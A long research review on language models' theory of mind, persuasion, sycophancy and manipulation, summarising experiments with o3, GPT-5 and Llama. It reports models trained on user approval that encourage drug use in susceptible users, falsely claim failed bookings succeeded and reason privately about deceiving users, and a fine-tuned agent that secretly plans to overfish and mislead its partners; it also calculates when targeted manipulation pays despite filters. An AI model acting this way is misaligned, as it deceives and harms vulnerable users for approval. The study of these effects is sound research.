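| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |

GPT-5 did about as well as the 67 human players, as did GPT-4.1 when it predicted first. Thinking about the opponent may not explain why models did better after predicting, because only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choice more often than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, yet both earned much more when they predicted first. Groups that changed their moves more often tended to earn more, so predicting first may have helped partly by making the models harder to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 outperformed people and adjusted to opponents of different sophistication, although the people had only three seconds per move.

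Some models also fail to account for what another player in a game has not been told. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model different professions and asked them to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one is a pilot and the other a baker, and the words are "runway", "dough", "uniform" and "house". If the pilot is told about the baker but the baker is told nothing about the pilot, both should pick "dough", since the baker has no reason to think of aviation. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated almost every time in such games. Most of the other 13 models, which were smaller, succeeded in 20% to 30% of games, and they often failed because the better-informed player ignored the other's lack of information. Even Gemini struggled when neither player was told the other's profession, unless the prompt told it to consider what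 the other player knew.

### Persuading someone whose views are hidden

Moore and colleagues designed a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose proposal A over proposals B and C. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, while the target lacks four and at first prefers C. The target will switch to A after learning two particular facts, but will choose B after learning all four.

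In one condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the other it had to ask. The first target was a bot that answered questions truthfully, accepted what it was told and never volunteered information. It always chose the proposal that best fitted its values and current information, so flattery and rhetoric had no effect.

Someone who discloses n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

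P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both facts that would spoil the plan. The bracket is the chance of mentioning both needed facts, given that neither spoiler has come up. The result is highest at n = 6, where it is only 7.5%.

Moore and colleagues compared o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, with human persuaders. Both tried to persuade a bot, and then people who either played a role with assigned values or used their own. The table shows how often the targets chose the persuader's proposal.

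| Target | Persuader | Target's views hidden | Target's views shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Bot | Human | 29% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with assigned values | Human | 34% | 35% |
| Person with own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| Person with own values | Human | 37% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 did very well when it could see the target's views and very poorly when it had to discover them. When the views were hidden, it disclosed an average of 5.3 facts per game and won 6% of the time. Disclosing five facts at random would win 7.4% of the time, so o3 did about as well as chance. People asked more questions than o3 (6.1 per game, compared with 4.7) and disclosed only 2.5 facts.

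With human targets, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders, though its lead was statistically reliable only when it could see the target's views. When the targets had assigned values that it could not see, it asked only 0.4 questions per game but persuaded 51% of them. The researchers calculated that the information it disclosed in those games would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time.

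People were easier to persuade than the bot because they volunteered information and could give way when two proposals looked equally good, whereas the bot stuck to its first choice. Persuaders could also change what people valued, for example by arguing that strict safety controls hide problems. The targets with assigned values were not simply fooled, since their choice served those values better than the bot's would have in 19% of their games and never served them worse.

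The results with people are less certain than those with the bot. Moore and colleagues excluded 182 of 413 games with assigned values and 224 of 422 with people's own values because the target's first choice did not fit those values. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games. They also caution that o3's failure against the bot doesn't prove that it lacks a causal model of minds. The model may have had trouble planning over several steps or keeping track of what it had learned, or it may have relied on the kind of cooperation that the bot did not provide.

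### Changing beliefs without conversation

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give characters particular beliefs by moving characters and objects between rooms. Characters go where the model sends them and believe only what they have observed. For example, the goal might be for Olivia to believe that the laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The model can bring Olivia and the laptop into the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception.

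GPT-5 achieved 80% of the goals that involved a false belief. Forty people who had passed two simple practice tasks achieved 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 48%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34%. The researchers also turned each goal into a story with questions about who believed what. Gemini answered every question correctly for 84% of the false-belief goals, more than any other model, but was much worse at bringing those beliefs about.

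GPT-5 failed the questions on 102 of the 440 false-belief goals but, unexpectedly, achieved 74 of those 102 by acting. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act may help them with tasks presented as action. If so, judging a model by its answers to questions about beliefs can underestimate its abilities as well as overestimate them.

GPT-5 succeeded and o3 failed on tasks that make different demands. Olivia's beliefs follow from what she has seen, and GPT-5 had full information about that. This resembles the condition in which o3 had access to the bot's views and beat people by 65% to 22%. In both cases the model had to work out which action would produce the desired belief. o3 failed when it first had to find out what the bot believed. An assistant usually has to find out what a new user believes too, although most users are more forthcoming than the bot. General progress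 may also explain part of the difference between the models, since GPT-5 is newer and no experiment described here gives both the same task.

Slater and colleagues leave open the possibility that GPT-5 solves these tasks with shortcuts rather than as people do. Its success rate varied more than people's when the researchers moved the same goals to another setting, such as from a hotel to a wedding reception. The beliefs and steps needed were the same, so a system that relied only on a general grasp of belief should not have been affected.

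### From "it predicts me" to "it understands me"

The argument that a predictive assistant understands its user needs three premises:

1. The assistant accurately predicts what I think, feel and do.
2. It makes these predictions by representing my beliefs, wishes and feelings.
3. Anything that represents a person's mental states and predicts the person from them understands that person.

If all three are true, the assistant understands me.

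The claim of accuracy is only partly true, since models predict many survey answers but often misjudge users' unspoken reactions, as in *ThoughtTrace*.

The claim about representation is harder to establish, because a model can predict accurately from associations. The claim also requires the model to use what it represents. Llama's answers about the shopper show that a model can have the right belief available and still predict as though it did not.

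The last premise depends on what "understand" means. On a modest reading, understanding people means being able to explain what they do, predict what they will do in new circumstances, and tell what would change their behavior. Some people would add that understanding requires having a mind, but whether assistants have one is a separate question.

One defence of the argument is that acting as if one had a skill is equivalent to having it, so there is nothing further that a system could lack. De Haan and colleagues, following Alan Turing, adopt this behaviourist view for their study. We judge friends by what they say and do, without examining their brains. But passing one test is not enough, even for a behaviourist. De Haan and colleagues note that Ullman's criticism still applies under this view, because a lack of real understanding shows up in the model's answers. A behaviourist should want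 to see the skill in unfamiliar stories, in choices and in conversation before agreeing that a system has it.

The critic replies that shallow associations can produce a lot of good behaviour before they fail. The tests with the flower on the chest, the sour milk and the persuasion bot each removed a familiar cue or added a step, and models that had looked competent did badly. On this view, an assistant's success with ordinary users mainly shows that those users are predictable and helpful.

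But people take shortcuts too. Human persuaders asked the bot an average of 6.1 questions per game when its views were hidden, but only 1.3 when they were persuading people who held their own values. If the bot had been told what those people were told, it would have switched in about 4% of games. Researchers such as Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill argue that people have both a fast, automatic way of tracking minds and a slow, effortful one that they rarely use. If understanding required a worked-out causal model at every moment, people would seldom understand each other.

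This reply works against anyone who thinks a shortcut rules out understanding. It is a weaker defense of o3, because people could change their approach when the shortcut stopped working. They won 29% of the games where rhetoric didn't help, and a few won every game they played. Moore and colleagues therefore treat theory of mind as the ability to use both methods and to switch between them. By that standard the evidence for people is also modest, since they lost most of those games and many found the task hard.

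### What would tell the views apart

The most useful cases are those in which a familiar cue and a person's belief would lead to different predictions. Researchers could give half of a group of users news that changes a belief, such as that the MPhil deadline has moved, and ask the assistant to predict what each person will do. If the assistant relied on a causal model, its predictions should change for the people who heard the news, and change differently for someone who had already applied. An associative system should do well only where the new situation resembled something in its training.

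The questions an assistant asks are also evidence. A system that tracks the gaps in its information about a person should ask more when it has less information, and stop when it has enough to act on. In the games with assigned values, o3 did the reverse, asking 2.2 questions when it could already see the target's views and 0.4 when it could not.

Steering could show whether a model uses a single representation of Sally's belief to predict different things about her. Researchers would look for a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to "Sally believes the marble is in the box" and push the activity along it while leaving the story unchanged. If the model's predictions of where Sally looks, what she tells Anne and what surprises her all changed together, they would depend on a shared representation of her belief. If only the prediction of where she looks changed, the model would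 seem to have separate associations for each prediction.

A behaviourist need not accept that last test. If two assistants behaved identically in every new situation but only one had a shared representation of belief, the behaviourist would say that both understand their users, and the critic would say that only one does. Both would expect the same behaviour from the two assistants, so their disagreement would be about what "understand" means. Current models do not yet present this case, since altered stories and uncooperative partners still expose differences in their behaviour.

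## How assumptions about the user change the answer

An assistant's assumptions about a user can change its answer, whether or not it understands the user. They may change the answer's form (its vocabulary, length and warmth) or its content (what it covers or advises). They may also make the answer less candid, when the assistant withholds or softens something true that bears on the user's decision.

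### One headache, two people asking

Someone might ask an assistant about a severe headache that came on within a minute. Many headaches like this are harmless, but some come from bleeding around the brain, which can kill, so anyone with a headache like this needs emergency care. The person asking could be a frightened patient who hopes it is nothing, or a nurse asking about someone in her care.

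The assistant can change the form of its answer by writing "bleeding around the brain" for the patient and "subarachnoid haemorrhage" for the nurse, and by opening the patient's answer with some sympathy. It can change the content by telling the patient to call an ambulance and telling the nurse what to check while she gets a doctor. Both answers are still based on the same facts. The assistant is less candid if it tries to calm the patient by writing that most headaches come from tension and that rest usually helps. Both statements are true, but they may lead the patient to stay at home.

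These effects can be hard to separate, because a plainer phrase may also be weaker. "Something serious" is simpler than "a bleed that can kill", but it's less likely to make anyone call an ambulance. One check is to imagine the patient reading the answer given to a nurse, with the jargon explained. If that would change the patient's decision, the answer given to the patient left out something they needed. Leaving out the death rate may be harmless, since the patient would call the ambulance without it, but a vague reply is harmful when the patient asks about the odds.

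By this standard, the chatbot was not candid when researchers made it represent the user as poor and it then denied that there were direct flights to Hawaii.

### What models assume when people ask for advice

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Cheng and colleagues suspected that assistants do this partly because they assume that people who ask for advice want comfort. To test this, they had models state their assumptions about the user just before answering. An open-ended version of this test produced the guesses about the MPhil applicant. In a structured version, the model scores the user from 0 to 1 on nine points and explains each score. Five points come from psychological research on the kinds of support people seek, such as emotional support, information and practical help. The researchers added four that they expected to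 affect sycophancy: whether the user wants validation, is right, knows more about the situation than the model, and wants an objective view.

One pair of test questions is about headaches. The first reads "This headache is probably nothing, right? I don't want it to be something bad." The second asks which symptoms distinguish harmless headaches from worrying ones. Across 48 pairs like this, on a range of topics, the models' average score for how much the user wanted validation was 0.83 for questions worded to get reassurance and 0.34 for those worded to get information. Their score for how right the user was stayed at 0.49.

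The main tests used requests for personal advice, messages about conflicts, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only forum posts whose writers were in the wrong. When the models described these users in their own words, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase. For the forum posts, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's responses and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For ordinary WildChat requests, even the single word "validation" appeared in only 2% of descriptions.

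The researchers then had another model rate the replies from 1 to 5 on three kinds of social sycophancy: validation (affirming the user's feelings), indirectness (hedging instead of making clear statements), and framing (accepting a premise that deserves a challenge). Replies tended to be more validating when the model assumed more strongly that the user wanted emotional support, with a rank correlation of 0.62. The assumption that the user was right correlated with framing at 0.47.

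A high validation score doesn't always indicate sycophancy as defined here. An answer that sympathised with the frightened patient and then told them to call an ambulance would score high on validation but still be honest. The framing score is closer to a measure of candour.

Assumptions can also build up over a long conversation. Cheng and colleagues had three models read eight transcripts, each over 500 turns long, from six people whose chatbot conversations had drawn them into harmful delusions. As the conversations went on, GPT-4o and Gemini gave higher scores to the assumptions the researchers linked to sycophancy, such as that the user wanted companionship or emotional support. Llama 3.3 70B's scores fell, possibly because it handles long texts less well. The users may have wanted more support over time, so the rising scores were not necessarily mistakes.

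### What steering adds to the correlation

These correlations don't show that the assumptions cause the flattery. A distressed message may lead a model both to report that the user wants comfort and to write a comforting reply, even if neither affects the other. The models also stated their assumptions just before replying, which may have made the replies more consistent with those assumptions. The researchers found that stating assumptions first could make the replies more sycophantic than usual.

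They therefore trained linear probes on two Llama models to predict each assumption's score from the network's activity, averaged over the user's message. To check the probes, they took 300 prompts and added a sentence telling the model to assume, for example, that the user was seeking emotional support, or was not. All but two of the 63 probes gave higher readings for the positive version. Both versions contained the words "seeking emotional support", so a probe that only detected those words would not have distinguished between them.

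The researchers then steered the models along the probes' directions while the models wrote their replies. Steering towards assumptions such as "wants emotional support" made replies more validating and less direct. Steering towards "wants information" or "wants practical help" made them less validating and slightly more willing to challenge the user's premise. The wording of the question stayed the same, as in the earlier steering experiments, so it cannot explain these changes.

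Steering towards the assumption that the user "wants an objective view" made replies more indirect, the opposite of what was expected, perhaps because a model trying to be objective avoids taking a side. Asking an assistant to be objective may therefore not get a more direct answer, although the steering experiments did not test that request.

Steering changed the warmth and directness of replies more than their candour. It had little effect on framing, and its effects were weak and inconsistent on trivia questions where users suggested a wrong answer and on cancer patients' questions that contained false beliefs. Cheng and colleagues point out that steering can't supply information a model lacks. A model that lacks the relevant facts about chemotherapy won't correct a patient's false belief about it, whatever it assumes about the patient.

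The experiments show that something along these directions affects the replies, but not that it is a single, distinct assumption. The researchers caution that the directions may capture language features that accompany an assumption, or that an unidentified factor may drive both. When steered, the larger Llama model's statements about the user shifted reliably in the expected direction for 17 of 27 probes, and the smaller model's for only 15 of 36. A model's stated assumptions are therefore an imperfect guide to what affects its reply.

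### Whether the assumption is wrong

Cheng and colleagues argue that models wrongly assume that people want from an assistant what they would want from a friend. They asked crowdworkers what kind of support people were seeking with the reassurance-seeking questions, and 94% of the answers were reassurance or emotional support. When crowdworkers said what they would expect if they asked an AI system the same questions, the figure fell to 58%. For the Reddit posts it fell from 68% to 54%.

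The two groups answered slightly different questions, because what someone expects from a machine may not be what they want from it. A person might expect only facts because they think machines are bad at comforting people. The researchers make a similar point. In a follow-up, they asked about the writer's intent in both conditions, and people again associated messages to an AI more with seeking information and practical help.

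Even at 58%, a model that assumed people asking such questions wanted support would be right more often than not. But it would misjudge the other 42%, and it could not identify them from the wording of their questions. Training on users' approval may also teach a model to flatter users, whatever it assumes about them.

### Expectations about users in general

An assistant also starts each conversation with expectations about users in general, which are the starting odds in the earlier calculation. *Social Priors* reports an experiment that changed these expectations by training copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on synthetic articles, research papers and forum threads describing how people use AI. Each copy's training set covered the same 1,625 situations but gave the users different motives. In one set, for example, researchers used literature reviews to make findings accessible to their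 peers and to practitioners, for the public's benefit. In another, they used them to hide contrary evidence and mislead funders. The other two sets described users who were legitimately advancing their own careers and users who just wanted the task done.

The models then played a trust game. Each model started with $10 and chose how much to send to another player. The amount sent was tripled, and the other player could return some of it. Sometimes the model first saw a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the other player had been either fair or exploitative. In some versions, a random device determined how much came back. The table shows the average amounts sent by models trained on the helpful (prosocial) and exploitative (antisocial) descriptions.

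| Record and recipient | Prosocial model | Antisocial model |
|---|---|---|
| Fair, a person | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| Fair, a user of AI assistants | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Fair, a random device | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Exploitative, a person | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Exploitative, a random device | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The antisocial model's distrust was directed mainly at people. Among recipients with a fair record, it was strongest towards users of AI assistants, the group the model had read about. The model sent most of its money to the device, so this was not a general reluctance to take risks. But the amounts are a rough measure of trust, since the original model sent more to a person with an exploitative record ($3.93) than to one with no record ($1.54). When the researchers repeated the experiment with OLMo, another open model, the antisocial version again sent more to a device ($3.5) than to a person with the same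 exploitative record ($1.5). But the prosocial version of OLMo sent the device even more ($6.5), whereas the prosocial version of Qwen had sent it less than the antisocial version did.

In a second simulation, five agents shared a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Whatever they left each month doubled, up to 100 tons, so catching ten tons each kept the stock full. All five groups made up only of the original model lasted the full 12 months. When the prosocial model replaced one member, 14 of 15 groups did. With one antisocial member, none of the 15 groups lasted that long, and the average was 3.7 months. In every run, the antisocial agent privately planned to mislead the others. In one, it planned to take 12 tons because the excess would look like a minor oversight, then told the others it hadn't meant to upset the balance.

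The model may have cheated because it learned to act like the people it had read about, rather than because it distrusted users. After the antisocial training, it also chose far more manipulative and callous answers on a personality test. The researchers then removed descriptions of how assistants behave from the training documents. The group with one agent trained on the remaining documents still collapsed every time, which ruled out those descriptions as the cause.

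The same model attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. Yet it helped considerably more than the original model with malicious requests and slightly less with harmless ones.

Its results on flattery complicate the account from Cheng and colleagues. In the original model, the correlation between the belief that the user wanted validation and how validating the reply was came to 0.31. It was slightly higher in the models trained on self-advancing users (0.34) and task-focused users (0.35), lower in the prosocial model (0.15), and near zero in the antisocial model (−0.02). The antisocial model was more inclined than the original to assume that users wanted validation, but its replies were the least sycophantic of all.

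One user didn't feel like helping their husband negotiate over a car repair. The original model described a person who felt unappreciated and wanted balance, while the antisocial model described someone using the repair as emotional leverage. A model that assumes the user wants reassurance seems to flatter them only if it is also inclined to give people what they want. The antisocial model's validation still rose with its belief that the user was right (0.35), so its replies depended at least partly on its assumptions about the user.

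The training documents in *Social Priors* were deliberately one-sided, and no human users took part. Even when antisocial documents made up only 1% of the additional training text, the model endorsed 64% of the claims about exploitative users, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text alone. The researchers point out that companies' reports on how people use and misuse AI may end up in the training data of later models.

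### Wording and a signed name

The templated conversations showed that hobbies and foods can change what a model assumes about its user, and writing style might do the same. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested wording that linguists associate more with women: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", "we" instead of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". They took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters from WildChat and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. For one visa letter request, the first version was a plain instruction to write the letter, and the second included "Could you possibly help us out by drafting a cover letter".

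Four models, including GPT-4, answered both versions. The women-associated wording generally got plainer responses, with shorter words and text suited to a lower school grade. For GPT-4, the researchers also measured formality on a scale based on the mix of parts of speech. Its emails scored 60.2 with the women-associated wording and 63.1 with the other, and its job applications scored 66.0 and 67.7. Politeness and signs of confidence did not differ reliably. The evidence that responses were also shorter is weak, since word count differed reliably only for GPT-4's emails.

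These differences are mostly in form, but form can matter in a job application. In a partial check, GPT-4 rated which writer seemed more competent in 103 pairs of its own letters. It rated 67 pairs as ties, chose the letter produced from wording associated with men in 25, and chose the other letter in 11.

To test whether the models simply copied the style of the request, Van Koevering and Field predicted features of GPT-4's responses from the same features of the requests. The formality of an email request explained only 3.7% of the variation in the response's formality, and no feature explained more than about a third. GPT-4 may still mirror requests in other ways. When a request began "Let's compose an email together", the response opened with a friendly offer to help before giving the draft. The researchers measured the whole response, including any opening like this, so the emails themselves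 may have differed less than the scores suggest.

The researchers also told the model to sign each document with a common man's or woman's name. The name had no detectable effect on the complexity of the responses, but the wording still did. Probes of a small Llama model's internal activity distinguished the two styles with 99% accuracy but the gender of the name with only 72%. Replacing the activity from one style with that from the other substantially changed the model's predictions of the next word, especially when done in the early layers. One likely reason for the difference between style and name is that style runs through the whole request, while the name appears once, at the end. The name also belongs to whoever signs the document, who may not be the user.

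Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use the wording as a proxy for gender. But if a model wrote more plainly because it assumed the user was a woman, a woman's name should have had some of the same effect. The results fit at least as well with models responding to tentative, conversational wording, whoever wrote it. Women would still get plainer letters on average if they write this way more often.

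The rewritten requests also exaggerate the style. The women-associated versions of the email requests contained nine hedges on average, and people rated these versions less realistic than the others (3.35 versus 4.33 out of 5). An ordinary "maybe" probably has a smaller effect.

### When tailoring is what a good adviser does

A good doctor talks differently to a frightened patient than to a nurse. Teachers, lawyers and friends also adjust what they say, often by guessing, because few people say how they feel. One could argue that assistants are only doing the same, and that giving the patient and the nurse identical answers would serve both badly. Cheng and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they warn against steering a model the same way for every user.

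Advisers can tailor their answers well or badly. A reasonable test is whether the user would accept the assumption and its effect if the assistant showed them both. A frightened patient would probably accept "I assumed you were frightened, so I used plain words", but not "so I didn't mention bleeding". The assumption is correct in both cases, so being right about the user isn't enough to justify how the assistant changes its answer.

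If a job applicant asks tentatively for a letter and gets a less formal one as a result, she could fairly object. The employer will read the letter, so the way she asked should have little influence on it. Van Koevering and Field likewise recommend training models to write for a document's audience. The harmless users whom the antisocial model treated as suspect would reject its assumption outright.

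The test is hard to apply to people who would rather not know. An assistant can't show a patient that it left out the chance of dying without revealing that there is one. It can ask beforehand whether they want to discuss the odds, as long as it still tells them what they need to know to decide whether to call an ambulance. Other users might accept flattery even after seeing it labelled. Showing them the blunter answer alongside it would at least make this an informed choice. When a request could endanger other people, the assistant can't rely on the user's consent, because someone planning harm would also object to being suspected.

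Users rarely get the chance to apply the test. Cheng and colleagues suggest a display where users could see and override the model's assumptions, though they don't know how people would respond to it. Such a display could also list an assumption that has little effect on the answer. An assumption's effect is even harder to show, because users see only the answer to the question as they worded it. The job applicant would have to send her request again in a different style to find out that the letter changed.

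## When anticipating a reaction becomes manipulation

An assistant may have to anticipate how a frightened patient will react to different wordings and choose the one that will get him to call an ambulance. A con artist chooses his words in much the same way. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement. Philosophers disagree about which part of that description matters most and whether the influence must also be hidden.

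### Three accounts and three cases

On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example if it worked as people imagine, changing what someone buys without any thought on their part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that this definition is too narrow. People who give in to a guilt trip or an exaggerated sales pitch are still thinking, yet most of us would call both tactics manipulation. A looser definition, which counts any influence that works by something other than reasons, is too broad because it would include graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body and even dressing up for a job interview.

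A second account, which Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978, defines manipulation as influencing someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, such as a readiness to feel guilty or a habit of misjudging percentages. But it is hard to say what counts as a weakness. A fear of heights, for example, is useful to someone standing on a rotten balcony. Robert Noggle's work suggests judging emotions and attention against ideals. An emotion falls short when it doesn't fit the situation, and attention falls short when it dwells on something less relevant to the choice.

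In the third account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits misdirection well, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the parent knows what the teenager is doing. *Interpersonal Manipulation* even claims that counterexamples have crippled both this account and the one about bypassing reason.

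Three cases show how the accounts differ:

- A tactful doctor tells a patient that 90% of people survive an operation. She could have said that 10% die, but she expects that wording to scare him out of an operation he needs.
- A betting company's software shows a man an advertisement minutes after he has lost a bet.
- An assistant expects the patient with the sudden headache to ignore polite advice. It writes that bleeding around the brain can kill and that he should call an ambulance now, which is true.

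| | Bypassing reason | Exploiting a weakness | Covert influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor gives only the survival rate | Only on the looser version | Yes, if she relies on the framing to get his consent | Yes |
| Betting advertisement after a loss | Only on the looser version | Yes | Partly: he sees the advertisement but not the reason for its timing |
| Blunt, accurate warning | Only on the looser version | No | Yes, if he doesn't know about the prediction |

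The bypassing account has the same result for all three cases, so it can't distinguish the warning from the betting advertisement. The covert account has nearly the same problem, because users rarely know what an assistant has predicted about them. Only the weakness account distinguishes the two. The patient's fear fits his situation and leads him to act for the right reason, whereas the bettor's urge to win back his money has nothing to do with whether the next bet is a good one. The doctor can avoid the problem by giving both figures, so that neither framing determines the patient's choice.

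A small change makes the warning manipulative. Suppose the assistant has a saved note that the patient's father died young, and the assistant tells him not to do to his children what his father did to him. This appeals to his guilt towards his children, which isn't evidence about the headache. The message might still save his life, and many philosophers would say that this can outweigh the wrong of manipulating him without removing it. But the assistant could have given the plain warning, and it should have tried that first.

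Concealment is still a useful warning sign, since people can resist pressure more easily when they can see it. One test is whether users would accept an assumption and its effect if they saw both. This test will identify the betting advertisement as manipulative, but it is less reliable for nagging and guilt trips, which can work even on people who object to them.

### Whether manipulation requires intent

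Iago means to ruin Othello, but some manipulators have no clear plan. Marcia Baron argues that people can be manipulative if they aim to get their way and are reckless about how they do it, even if they are unaware of that aim. Software is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out notifications and page designs and keeps whatever gets more people to buy, vote or stay. It could end up with tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

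An influence can be manipulative without anyone intending it to be. The bettor is in the same position whether a marketer chose the timing or software found by trial and error that people click more after a loss. One could reserve the word "manipulation" for beings with intentions, but calling the algorithm's effects something else would not change the bettor's position.

A definition of manipulation that doesn't require intent needs some other condition. Otherwise, a sad song that happens to send someone back to a bad relationship would count as manipulation. A reasonable condition is that some process selected the influence because it works, regardless of whether it works by giving people good reasons. This is close to Michael Klenk's view that manipulators are negligent about whether their methods reveal reasons. Intent still matters for blame, which falls on the people who set up the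 selection and could have foreseen the results.

### Training a model on users' approval

Training on user feedback is a selection process of this kind. It makes a model more likely to give answers that users rate highly, whatever the reason for the rating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what this can do to Llama 3 8B, a small open model that had already received safety training.

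They did not use real people. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a good or bad rating, like a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process. They built four kinds of situation:

- Users tell a therapy chatbot that they want to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rate it well if it supports them.
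- Users ask the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails, and they can't see the error.
- Users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and have a good experience if they do.
- Users ask political questions that reveal their own opinions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The therapy chatbot encouraged violence and drug use, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. When users were undecided, the model left out the drawbacks of the harmful choice, and many more users chose it. The model also agreed with even the most extreme political views. Gemma 2, another open model, also became much more harmful in versions with up to 27 billion parameters.

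In these first tests, every user rewarded the harmful answers. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into two groups. One group had backgrounds that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded harmful encouragement. The other group seemed independent and rewarded good advice.

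Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while advising the others properly. It gave opposite advice to two users who differed only in the description of their character. Any difference between the groups that the model could detect was enough, even if the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

### Why targeting pays

A hypothetical example shows why training can produce this result. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation, and an honest answer earns a reward of 0.5 from everyone. A manipulative answer earns 1 from susceptible users and −1 from the others, who notice the manipulation and resent it.

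| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Answers everyone honestly | 0.5 |
| Manipulates everyone | 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −0.96 |
| Manipulates only susceptible users | 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51 |

Without a way to tell users apart, honesty is by far the better policy. With perfect information, targeting is slightly better. In between, the result depends on mistakes. Suppose the model finds every susceptible user but also misidentifies a fraction f of the others. Its average reward is then

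0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × [(1 − f) × 0.5 + f × (−1)] = 0.51 − 1.47f.

This is higher than 0.5 only if f is below 0.01 / 1.47, or about 0.7%. If the model misidentifies 1% of the other users, targeting earns about 0.495, so honesty earns more. At 0.1%, targeting earns about 0.509. A more accurate user model therefore increases the reward for manipulation, even if the users have not changed.

The same calculation applies to a single user. If the probability that this user is susceptible is p, a manipulative answer scores p − (1 − p) on average, which exceeds the honest answer's 0.5 when p is above 0.75. The starting odds that the user is susceptible are 2 to 98. Suppose a cue is ten times as common among susceptible users as among others. One such cue raises the probability to 17%, two independent ones to 67% and three to 95%, so the manipulative answer scores higher on average only after the third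 cue. An assistant that remembers past conversations is more likely to see that many cues.

This incentive exists only because the reward doesn't count the harm. If the reward subtracted 0.6 for harming a susceptible user, a manipulative answer would score 0.4, and an honest answer would score higher however accurately the model identified such users. The gain from targeting is also only 0.01. Some training methods might not detect a difference that small, but a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would see a slight improvement and no cause for alarm.

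### What the safeguards did

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. But the models trained with 2% susceptible users had already scored the same on those tests as before the feedback training, which is unsurprising because the tests contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful answers.

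The researchers then used a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that kept the harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model being trained could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

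In response to filtering, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The invented rewards can explain this too. Suppose a manipulative answer to a susceptible user earns −1 instead of 1 when a filter catches it. If the filter catches a share q of these answers, their average reward is 1 − 2q, so manipulation is no longer the better-rewarded choice once the filter catches more than a quarter of them. But a subtler tactic that the filter catches only 10% of the time still earns 0.8 on average, so the filter leaves a reward for manipulation it rarely detects.

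The researchers also asked a model trained with 10% susceptible users to reason in private before answering. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and often showed a willingness to deceive the user for that purpose. The researchers are cautious about treating this as evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The advice is manipulative in either case, because training selected it for the approval it won.

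### Limits of the simulation, and later evidence

All the ratings came from simulated users following instructions about what to reward, so the study can't show how many real people would reward encouragement to take drugs. Williams and colleagues call the setup with undecided users unrealistic, but they argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would give similar ratings. That seems plausible, but real susceptible users may be less consistent than simulated ones and harder to recognise.

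The model also received a description of each user's character, which an assistant would usually have to infer. Memory may narrow this gap, since some of the entries that Dash and colleagues found in ChatGPT's memory, such as a fear of failure or loneliness, are similar to the traits in the simulation. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and attempts to train over as many as ten were too unstable to produce much more harm, so the study provides little evidence about slow manipulation over weeks.

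Studies of real people support parts of the argument. In a study published at about the same time, Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings can teach models to convince people that wrong answers are right. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines something closer to reaction prediction. The researchers used 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o tried to change people's political views to train a second model, which predicted how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the largest predicted shift.

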